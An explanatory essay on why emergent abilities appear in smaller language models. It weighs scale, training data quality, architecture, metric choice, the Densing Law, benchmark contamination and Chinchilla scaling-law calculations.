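# Scale, Architecture and Data Quality as Explanations for Early Emergence in Smaller Language Models

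## What is an emergent ability, and what would make it early?

Emergent abilities are skills that small language models lack and larger ones have. Adding three-digit numbers is a standard example. Researchers first saw many of these skills in models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and later saw some of them in much smaller models. The proposed causes of this early emergence at smaller sizes are more training, better training text, a different internal design, or some combination of the three.

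### The basic quantities

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, roughly a word fragment, in a text. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, about 6 × N × D for a standard dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

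*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3 family, eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. For the model with 13 billion parameters (13B), the rule gives 6 × 13 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. Brown and colleagues found that the loss fell as a power law as compute grew, with at most a slight departure from it.

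After pre-training, a user can give the model a task in plain text. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 tests, followed by a new case for the model to complete. One-shot prompting gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction. Doing a new task this way, without any change to the model's parameters, is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns the task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. If it is mostly recognition, the content of the training text probably matters a good deal.

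Individual skills can improve abruptly even when the loss falls smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6B parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, the 13B model 8% of the time and the 175B model 80%. The loss is an average over many predictions, so a skill that affects few of them can jump without changing the loss much.

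### The 2022 definition and its thresholds

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and the later debate starts from this definition. In practice, the researchers looked for performance that stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it, at a point called the emergence threshold. They went through 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, and listed 67 as emergent. Two of them classified the tasks by hand and published all the classifications, since what counts as "near chance" is partly a matter of judgement.

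The thresholds below come from their tables and figures. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, Gopher and Chinchilla come from DeepMind.

| Task | Family | Smallest model above chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 68B | about 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
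| MMLU | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-3 | none up to 175B | – |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM | 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Word in Context, one example | GPT-3 | none up to 175B | – |

Thresholds differed between families from the start, though some rows are not directly comparable. The MMLU entries cover different numbers of subjects (57 for GPT-3, 26 for Gopher, 30 for Chinchilla), and the TruthfulQA questions were chosen specifically to defeat GPT-3 models. A threshold also marks the point where a family begins to perform better than chance, which is far from mastery. For example, GPT-3 reaches the threshold for three-digit addition at 13B, where it gets 8% of answers right.

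The arithmetic rows come from a shared benchmark, but even their thresholds are imprecise because each family has only a handful of sizes. The threshold lies between 6.7B and 13B parameters for GPT-3 and between 29B and 68B for LaMDA. These ranges are far apart in parameters but meet in compute, because the 13B GPT-3 model took 2.31 × 10²² operations to train and the 29B LaMDA model, which still failed, took 2.30 × 10²². LaMDA's compute threshold could therefore be almost the same as GPT-3's or as much as ten times higher.

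The two models with equal compute give the most informative comparison in the table. LaMDA had more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on different text and less than half as many tokens (132 billion against 300 billion), and GPT-3 did better. Neither parameter count nor compute alone determines where arithmetic appears. But the comparison is confounded because several inputs differ at once, so nobody can say which of them made the difference. LaMDA's own jump is similarly confounded, because the 68B model that succeeded was trained on 292 billion tokens, over twice as many as the 29B model that failed.

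GPT-3 offers a cleaner comparison because all eight models were trained on the same number of tokens from the same mixture of text. But compute still rises with size, and so does depth, the number of layers the input passes through, which goes from 32 at 6.7B parameters to 40 at 13B and 96 at 175B. Wei and colleagues did not plot abilities against the amount of training text because many model families used the same amount for every size. The early evidence therefore came almost entirely from varying scale, and little could be learned from it about other factors.

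### Two meanings of "early"

An ability can emerge early across models or within a single training run. Across models, early means that the ability appears at a smaller size or with less training compute than before. Within a run, it means that the ability appears after fewer training steps, which researchers check by testing saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. The parameter count stays fixed during a run, while tokens and compute accumulate. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found that different grammatical abilities improved at different checkpoints while the training loss fell smoothly.

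A model can also be early by size but late by compute. Suppose a 7B model learned three-digit addition only after training on 2 trillion tokens. It would be about half the size of GPT-3's 13B model, but its training would have taken 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations, more than three times as many as the 13B model's. Size matters to someone who wants to run the model on a laptop, while someone paying for the training run would care more about compute.

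Faster learning within a training run also doesn't guarantee that a smaller model will be able to do the task. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem requiring *l* sequential steps of computation might need a number of layers roughly proportional to *l*. If this holds for a task, a change to the training text could make the ability appear earlier in training in every model with enough layers, without helping models that have too few.

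### The candidate causes

According to the scale explanation, abilities depend on how much training a model has had, and later small models had more of it per parameter. Increasing model size is then only one way to lower the loss, and training on more tokens is another. A stricter version ties abilities to the loss itself. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes such a redefinition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

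A second explanation is data quality, which means any property of the training text other than its amount. This includes how well the text is filtered, how simple its language is, how well it covers a skill, and how much it repeats. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues filtered their web crawl from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes, removed near-duplicates, and sampled more often from the sources they trusted. Training therefore went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the average web page less than once. All eight sizes of GPT-3 shared this mixture, so it cannot explain why 13B did better than 6.7B, but it might be part of why GPT-3 did better than LaMDA.

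A model's architecture is the arrangement of its computations, which covers its depth and width, its attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text), and the rule for which positions can exchange information. The architecture explanation is that some designs learn a skill sooner than others given the same training text and number of parameters.

The Word in Context test shows how hard it can be to choose between such explanations in advance. GPT-3 stayed at chance at every size, and Brown and colleagues suspected the architecture, or the training objective that went with it, because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right. They suggested trying a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, which also reads left to right, later rose above chance when Google scaled it from 62B to 540B parameters, with 780 billion training tokens at both sizes,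 so scale was enough. A two-way model might still have succeeded with a fraction of the compute.

The fourth view is that no single input explains early emergence, because the effect of one input depends on the level of another, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, better text might help only models with enough layers to use it, in which case an experiment that varied the text only in shallow models would find no effect. Wei and colleagues leaned towards this view in 2022, although people often cite their paper for the claim that abilities need a certain model size. They wrote that emergence is best viewed "as a function of many correlated variables", that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, and that new architectures, better data or better training procedures might bring abilities to smaller models.

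### How much of the jump comes from the metric?

All of this assumes that there is a jump to explain. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and *p* rises smoothly with size. Suppose also that an answer counts only if all *L* of its tokens are right. If the errors are independent, then

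accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

For an answer of five tokens this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Answers fully right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

As *p* rises, the last column falls in a straight line, while the middle one barely moves at first and then rises steeply. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the middle column, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Small test sets sharpen the effect. A model with *p* = 0.2 answers about one question in 3,000 correctly, so on a test of a few hundred questions it will most likely score zero and appear unable to do the task.

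Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, performance jumped on the longer answers. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the curve became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the cases Wei had labelled emergent used one of two scoring rules, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks or none. For LaMDA, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also produced jumps deliberately in image-compressing networks. The networks' error fell smoothly, but they seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when the score counted only images with error below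 a chosen threshold.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the headline claim suggests. The four models had 350 million, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters, which leaves a 26-fold gap where arithmetic performance rises sharply, and a smooth line through four points is weak evidence about what happens within that gap. The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two rules. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, but it still roughly matched the observed curves. They also say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

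Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection that scoring methods create the jumps, but thought it was at best part of the explanation. They pointed out that jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require the model to produce a long string correctly, and under scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Neither argument has held up well. A multiple-choice grade is a step function, and in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and one version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error per token rose only a little.

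In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small LaMDA models while accuracy stayed near chance, as the metric objection predicts. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out its answer, the loss curve also bent where accuracy began to rise sharply. This is harder to dismiss, because a purely smooth process should not bend there. Later work, including *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), reports jumps that remain when the measure is the probability of the correct token.

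There is also some disagreement about what the objection would show if it were entirely right. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li notes that the objection gives no way to predict which metrics will jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. The same article reports Wei's view that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. This seems fair for someone who needs correct sums, but it does not make the jump evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

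For early emergence the objection settles less than one might expect, and its own formula shows why. Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss per token fall with size as (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *α* is negative and *c* is a constant of the model family, and they set *p* = exp(−loss). Solving for the size at which accuracy reaches some level *a* gives

*N* = *c* × (−ln *a* / *L*)^(1/*α*)

The test fixes *a* and *L*, so they are the same for every model family. The constants *c* and *α* depend on training. If two families have the same *α* and one has half the *c* of the other, it crosses the threshold at half the size, however sharp the curve looks. The choice of metric may explain why GPT-3's arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly, but it cannot explain why LaMDA needed a larger model on the same test with the same scoring.

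The metric can exaggerate the difference. Two small models with *p* at 0.7 and 0.9 score 17% and 59% on a five-token answer, and a reader who sees only those scores will think one has the ability and the other hardly does. If two studies use different scoring rules or prompts, one model's apparent head start may come from the test alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, separating easy from hard items, varying the prompts, and looking inside the model for progress that precedes the visible jump. Few comparisons between released models include all four checks.

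## What do comparisons between existing models show?

The 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues contains an early case of a smaller model succeeding where larger ones had failed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM 62B scored above chance, while GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B scored near chance. This supports their view that scale is not the only factor, but it gives much less evidence about what the other factors are.

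### PaLM 62B against two larger models

The 14 tasks have little in common. In one, the model has to name a film from a row of emoji. In another, it has to solve cryptic crossword clues. Two concern the meaning of metaphors. Others include logic grid puzzles, reading comprehension from the GRE (an American admissions test), spotting anachronisms, recognising words drawn in keyboard characters, and answering questions in Persian.

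PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 of the 42 tasks on which no model before PaLM had done so. Most of the other 28 presumably needed the 540B version. Wei and colleagues do not list any tasks on which PaLM 62B did worse than GPT-3 or LaMDA, so it is hard to say how one-sided the comparison was.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
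| PaLM 62B | 62B | 780B | 12.6 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 175B | 175B | 300B | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA 137B | 137B | 674B | 4.9 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

Wei and colleagues describe PaLM 62B as having fewer parameters and less training compute than the other two models. However, it used only about 8% less compute than GPT-3, because it was about a third of the size but was trained on 2.6 times as many tokens. PaLM 62B was therefore early in terms of size but hardly early in terms of compute. This comparison doesn't rule out that the extra tokens account for PaLM 62B's entire advantage over GPT-3.

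LaMDA is harder to explain that way. It had more than twice PaLM 62B's parameters, used nearly twice the compute and was trained on 86% as many tokens. Something other than the quantity of training made a difference, unless the last 14% of the tokens was decisive, which seems unlikely.

Wei and colleagues offer two possible explanations: PaLM's training text contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and PaLM encoded numbers digit by digit. They call the digit encoding an architectural difference, but it is part of tokenisation, the rule for cutting text into tokens. Neither explanation covers all 14 tasks. Splitting numbers into digits could plausibly help with arithmetic, but none of the tasks is an arithmetic test. Having more languages in the training text would naturally explain the result on the Persian questions, but it is a poor explanation for the result on the emoji films.

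The Persian task allows a slightly finer analysis because PaLM 8B, trained on the same 780 billion tokens as PaLM 62B, stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability required both PaLM's training text and a size of 62B. Their claim about size is fairly solid because it rests on a comparison within one model family, but their claim about text is weaker because PaLM differs from GPT-3 and LaMDA in more than its training text.

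GPT-3 and PaLM differ in the amount and mixture of their training text, their tokenisation and their architecture. For GPT-3, OpenAI drew about 60% of the training tokens from a filtered web crawl, 22% from a collection of linked web pages, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. GPT-3's layers alternate between attention that can reach every earlier token and attention that reaches only nearby tokens.

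Wei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested these differences one by one, and say this is because of the compute required. A rough calculation supports this reason. If each of the four differences has two options, there are 16 possible models, including GPT-3 and PaLM 62B. Training the other 14 at about 3 × 10²³ operations each would take 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than one and a half times what Google used to train PaLM 540B. Smaller versions would take less compute, but they would probably fail all 14 tasks whatever the combination of options.

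### Instruction following at 68B, 11B and 1.3B

The reported threshold for following instructions fell within about a year. This ability depends on fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In a Google experiment called FLAN, researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models on many tasks phrased as instructions, then tested them on instructions for new tasks. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning worsened performance on the new tasks for models of 8B parameters or fewer and improved it only for models of 68B or more. Pre-training the 68B model took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

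Shortly afterwards, Sanh and colleagues obtained similar behaviour from an 11B model of the T5 family. T5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network processes the whole prompt and a second part generates the answer. LaMDA is decoder-only, meaning it has only the second part. Wei and colleagues note that encoder-decoders usually do better than decoder-only models after fine-tuning, so architecture is a plausible explanation for the smaller model's success.

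However, the fall from 68B to 11B may be smaller than it looks. FLAN's results put the threshold for LaMDA between 8B and 68B, so an 11B LaMDA model might also have passed. T5 and LaMDA are also separate families with separate pre-training, so even a real difference between them would not show that the encoder was the cause.

OpenAI's InstructGPT lowered the figure to 1.3B, but on a different kind of measure. It was trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers people rate highly. Human raters then preferred the 1.3B model to much larger ones across a broad range of uses. Such ratings are useful for choosing a model for a product, but they have no chance level, so they cannot show that the smaller model had an ability the larger ones lacked. The raters may have been rewarding answers that did what the user asked, which a larger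 model could have produced with a better prompt.

InstructGPT also complicates the idea of a threshold in parameters or pre-training compute, because the change was in fine-tuning, which neither measure includes. Fine-tuning may create an ability, or it may reveal one that was present after pre-training but did not show in ordinary use. Comparing the finished models would not distinguish these cases.

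### Where small open models stand now

Small models have since scored well above chance at sizes far below at least one of the best-known thresholds of 2022. The lowest threshold for MMLU was then 70B parameters, for Chinchilla. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (2026) reports an independent test of 25 open models on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. The best, Qwen3 1.7B, answered 57.2% of MMLU questions correctly, against 25% for guessing among the four options. It has about one-fortieth of Chinchilla's parameters and one-hundredth of GPT-3's.

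The test used only six MMLU tasks, and the choice of tasks affects the score. The stronger models did best on marketing, while global facts and college mathematics were among the hardest tasks. The 57.2% score is therefore not comparable with a score on the full benchmark, but it is 32 points above chance, which is too large a margin for an easy selection of subjects to explain.

Scores ran from 19.0% to 57.2%. Three Granite4 models also passed 50%, while ten of the 25 models performed near or below chance. Small models built in the late 2020s therefore do not automatically have the ability, and something about how developers made Qwen3 and Granite4 must explain their lead over the weakest ten.

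Developers' reports suggest why it is hard to identify what lets some smaller models match larger ones. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes Index-1.9B, an open model whose developers call it competitive with open models several times its size. They trained it on 2.8 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,500 per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. This comes to about 3.2 × 10²² operations, a tenth of GPT-3's total. They also made the network deep and narrow, modified its output layer, and concentrated curated text in the last phase of training. The model thus combined more tokens, a different architecture and better text, much as PaLM had.

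### The Densing Law

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) try to summarise many such comparisons in a single trend. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. For example, a 4B model with a density of 3 performs like a 12B reference model.

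To find the effective size, they first trained six small reference models, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured each one's loss on the test answers and fitted a formula in which the loss falls as parameters *N* and tokens *D* grow:

*L* = *aN*^(−*α*) + *bD*^(−*β*)

The small models mostly score at chance, so Xiao and colleagues used stronger models from their own MiniCPM-3 series to estimate how loss translates into test scores. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which is flat near chance and near the maximum score. They then worked backwards through both steps, converting a test score into a loss and the loss into an effective size, assuming that the reference model had 1 trillion training tokens.

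They applied this to 29 open base models (models without later instruction tuning) and five benchmarks: MMLU, the reasoning test BBH, the mathematics test MATH, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. A line through the highest densities at each date gives

ln *ρ*_max = *At* + *B*

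with *t* in days and *A* ≈ 0.0073. Density therefore doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives the updated result, from 51 models released up to April 2025, as a doubling about every 3.5 months. Over the 26 months covered, that would multiply the best density by roughly 170.

If this is right, the size needed for a given score has fallen very quickly. But the law describes the combined effect of everything developers changed, and its definition makes that unavoidable. Suppose a developer took the reference recipe, altered nothing about the text or the architecture, and trained a model of *N* parameters on *D* tokens, with *D* above the assumed *D*₀ of 1 trillion. Setting its loss equal to that of a reference model of size *N̂* gives

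*N̂*^(−*α*) = *N*^(−*α*) − (*b*/*a*) × (*D*₀^(−*β*) − *D*^(−*β*))

The last bracket is positive, so *N̂* is larger than *N* and the density exceeds 1. Longer training alone therefore raises the measured density. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density mostly to more and better training text, but do not estimate how much quantity and quality each contributed.

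The choice of models raises further doubts, because the line follows only the best model at each date, and a running maximum cannot fall. The maximum also tends to rise as more groups release models, since there are more chances of an unusually good one. The good fit (an R² of about 0.91) is therefore less impressive than it would be for a line through all the models. Developers also reported most of the scores themselves.

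Xiao and several co-authors work at Tsinghua University, and others work at the company ModelBest. The same team releases the MiniCPM models, including MiniCPM-3-4B, which is one of the two densest models they name. They also trained the reference family on MiniCPM-3-4B's training text. The trend may still be real, but an independent replication with another reference family would be useful. The density measure also relies on a long extrapolation. The largest reference model was trained on about 50 billion tokens, while the formula assigns effective sizes at 1 trillion, 20 times as many.

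The law provides little evidence about emergence, meaning the point at which a model first rises above chance. Xiao and colleagues started the main trend with Llama-1 because most earlier open models could not get meaningful scores on the five benchmarks, so the trend tracks how the size needed for a respectable score falls once some models have the ability. A separate fit on MMLU alone does go back to GPT-3, with a doubling time of about 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and 95 days after it.

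### How much of the progress is leaked test questions?

All of these comparisons rely on benchmark scores to measure ability. If the test questions were in the training text, a model can recall answers it could not work out. Later models are more likely to have been trained on the questions because the benchmarks have been on the web for longer. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models partly for this reason. They concede that this precaution is not enough, because many developers now mix fine-tuning data into pre-training, and they leave the problem to future work.

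Contamination can have a large effect on small models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on ordinary web text with the MATH test set added. A single copy of the test set lowered the error below the level that a standard scaling law predicts for unlimited compute on clean text. MATH is one of the five benchmarks behind the Densing Law. The researchers note that the effect on much larger models could differ, but this report is about small models.

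Contamination during fine-tuning can also raise benchmark scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned one 7B model on 15,000 clean examples and another on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks and the clean one 42.5%. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition mathematics test, contamination nearly doubled the score, from 21.7% to 40.0%. But a third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so one cannot tell from a high score alone whether the training data was contaminated.

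It is less clear how often this happens in released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four open base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test item as leaked if the model then wrote that item's full question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt.

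| Base model | GSM8K items leaked | HumanEval items leaked | MMLU items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 9.1% | under 0.1% |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 6.7% | under 0.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 73.8% | 0.5% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 96.3% | 6.9% |

GSM8K contains school-level math word problems. In 2022, step-by-step prompting helped on such problems only in models with at least 68B parameters. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE-5.5-Flash's average score across the suite fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. Its GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%.

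That last fall does not show that the model was unable to solve the problems, because 80.1% of the items were marked wrong in advance and the highest possible score was 19.9%. The model scored 17.2%, so it solved about 86% of the problems it had not reproduced, compared with about 92% of those it had. Some of the remaining items may also have been in its training text, since a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it. The test shows that the model had seen test problems in training, but not how well it would do on new ones.

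Leakage also varies widely by model and benchmark, which makes it difficult to apply one correction to a whole trend. None of the four models is small, so the rates may not carry over to small models. MMLU leakage was low in three of the four and moderate in the last, which is mildly reassuring about the MMLU comparisons. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes leakage from the subtler practice of training on examples written to resemble a benchmark, which a search for exact copies cannot detect.

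### Skills may have moved more than facts

New questions partly avoid the problem. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. The questions, which covered facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions, were given to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Li argues that a model cannot work out such facts, so it has to store them, and storage takes parameters. Wei and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2022 about answering questions from memory.

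Li fitted accuracy to the logarithm of model size and to release date. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15 percentage points. Newer models recalled hardly more facts than older models of the same size. Accuracy at a fixed model size rose by an estimated 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. It should have risen by about 1.3 points a month if density doubled every 3.5 months for this kind of question.

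Scores on the standard benchmarks did rise. Using results that developers had published, Li found the following gains at fixed size:

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Models | Gain per month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |

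Li takes this to mean that developers have learned to fit reasoning and language skills, but not facts, into fewer parameters. Contamination would produce much the same pattern, because public benchmarks can leak into training data and newly written questions mostly cannot. SimpleQA is some evidence for Li's interpretation, since it is public and did not drift, but ten models is a small sample.

Two of Li's methodological choices are reasons to treat the flat trend with some caution. Li counted refusals as wrong answers, which would hide a gain in stored knowledge if newer open models decline to answer more often. Li also discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This removes badly worded questions, but it also favours questions on which accuracy rises with size. Even so, these two choices seem unlikely to account for all of the wide gap between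 0.13 and 1.3 points.

Li also notes that very small models and many older mid-sized ones are missing from developers' tables because they score near chance. Published scores therefore leave out many small models that failed. The independent Raspberry Pi test, in which ten of 25 models failed, is probably more representative.

### What one small success can establish

One genuine success below a given number of parameters refutes the claim that an ability needs that many, whatever the cause of the success. Qwen3 1.7B is strong evidence that better-than-chance MMLU scores do not require 70B parameters, subject to the doubts about leakage. Failures are weaker evidence. LaMDA 137B's failure on the metaphor tasks shows only that this model, with its particular training, could not do them. The sizes in the 2022 tables are therefore best read as upper limits on the parameters an ability needs,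 and the true minimum may be much lower.

Finding out which input lowered the limit requires a different kind of evidence. Comparing more pairs of released models is of limited help because developers tend to adopt longer training, cleaner text and newer designs at about the same time. The same problem affects Meta's LLaMA-13B, which outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks after training on far more text. Gemma-2-9B is also hard to compare because it learned partly from the outputs of a larger Gemma model.

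A more useful comparison changes only one factor. The Index-1.9B release includes two models, Pure and Boost, to isolate the effect of adding instruction data to pre-training. If Boost does better on a benchmark, the instruction data is the likely reason, because the two models have the same size and design. Testing whether the same data would help a model ten times larger, or one with fewer layers, would require more pairs.

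## Is the cause simply more training and lower loss?

Small models released since 2022 have usually had far more training per parameter than GPT-3. This extra training could explain early emergence without better text or a better design, provided that it makes up for having fewer parameters and that models that predict text equally well have the same abilities.

### The Chinchilla formula

Until 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to train larger models. They were following Kaplan and colleagues, who advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers therefore trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

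Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, challenged this advice with over 400 training runs at DeepMind, using models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

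They trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it over a run, and the final loss is lowest if the decline ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so they measured the losses for shorter training while the learning rate was still high. This made those losses higher than necessary and skewed their advice.

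Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the final loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, however long the training. *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from stopping after *D* tokens. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. With these values, doubling the number of parameters cuts *A*/*N*^*α* by 21%, and doubling the number of tokens cuts *B*/*D*^*β* by 18%.

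The formula adds separate terms for model size and training tokens, so it assumes that extra tokens lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. It has no terms for the training text, tokeniser or architecture, so any effect they have is reflected only in its constants.

### GPT-3 against a 13B model

For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the published constants give

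*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/(1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00

Short training adds about four times as much to this model's loss as limited size does. A 13B model trained on 1 trillion tokens has a larger size term (0.148) but a smaller token term (0.179), and its loss is only slightly higher, at 2.02. On average (a geometric mean), the larger model gives the correct next token a probability of 13.5% and the smaller one 13.3%. The 13B model would need only a quarter of the compute, even assuming that its training text is no better.

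However, the published constants are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper, working out each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the token term by about 13% for a typical run. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values.

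The refitted formula is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The refit is probably the better guide, because it implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which matches what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended and used. The published constants imply about 70. The refit's weakness is that it relies on losses read from colours, which are accurate only to about 0.01.

The choice of constants makes little difference to GPT-3's predicted loss but a large difference to what extra tokens can do for a small model:

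| Calculation | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a 175B model on 300B tokens | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Loss of a 13B model on 1T tokens | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Lowest possible loss of a 1B model | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| Tokens a 13B model needs to match the 175B model | 1.4T | 5.7T |
| Compute for that, relative to the 175B model | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Smallest model that could ever match the 175B model | 1.4B | 6.0B |

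With the published constants, a 13B model can match GPT-3's loss using a third of the compute. With the refitted constants, it needs 40% more compute than GPT-3, so emergence would be early for the model's size but late for the compute used. The estimate of 5.7 trillion tokens is rough because the standard error of *B* is more than half of *B*.

LLaMA-13B is the real counterpart of this example. Meta trained it on about 1 trillion tokens, fewer than it used for the largest LLaMA models. LLaMA-13B scored higher on MMLU than GPT-3, which answered 43.9% of the questions correctly. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13B model also outperforms GPT-3 more generally, at less than a tenth of the size.

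Longer training explains a good part of this result but probably not all of it. With either set of constants, the 13B model should have performed slightly worse than GPT-3. Under the refitted formula, its predicted loss equals that of a 40B model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The extra tokens would then make LLaMA-13B perform like a model three times its size, but it beat GPT-3, which is 13 times its size. The published constants give a larger equivalent size of 92B.

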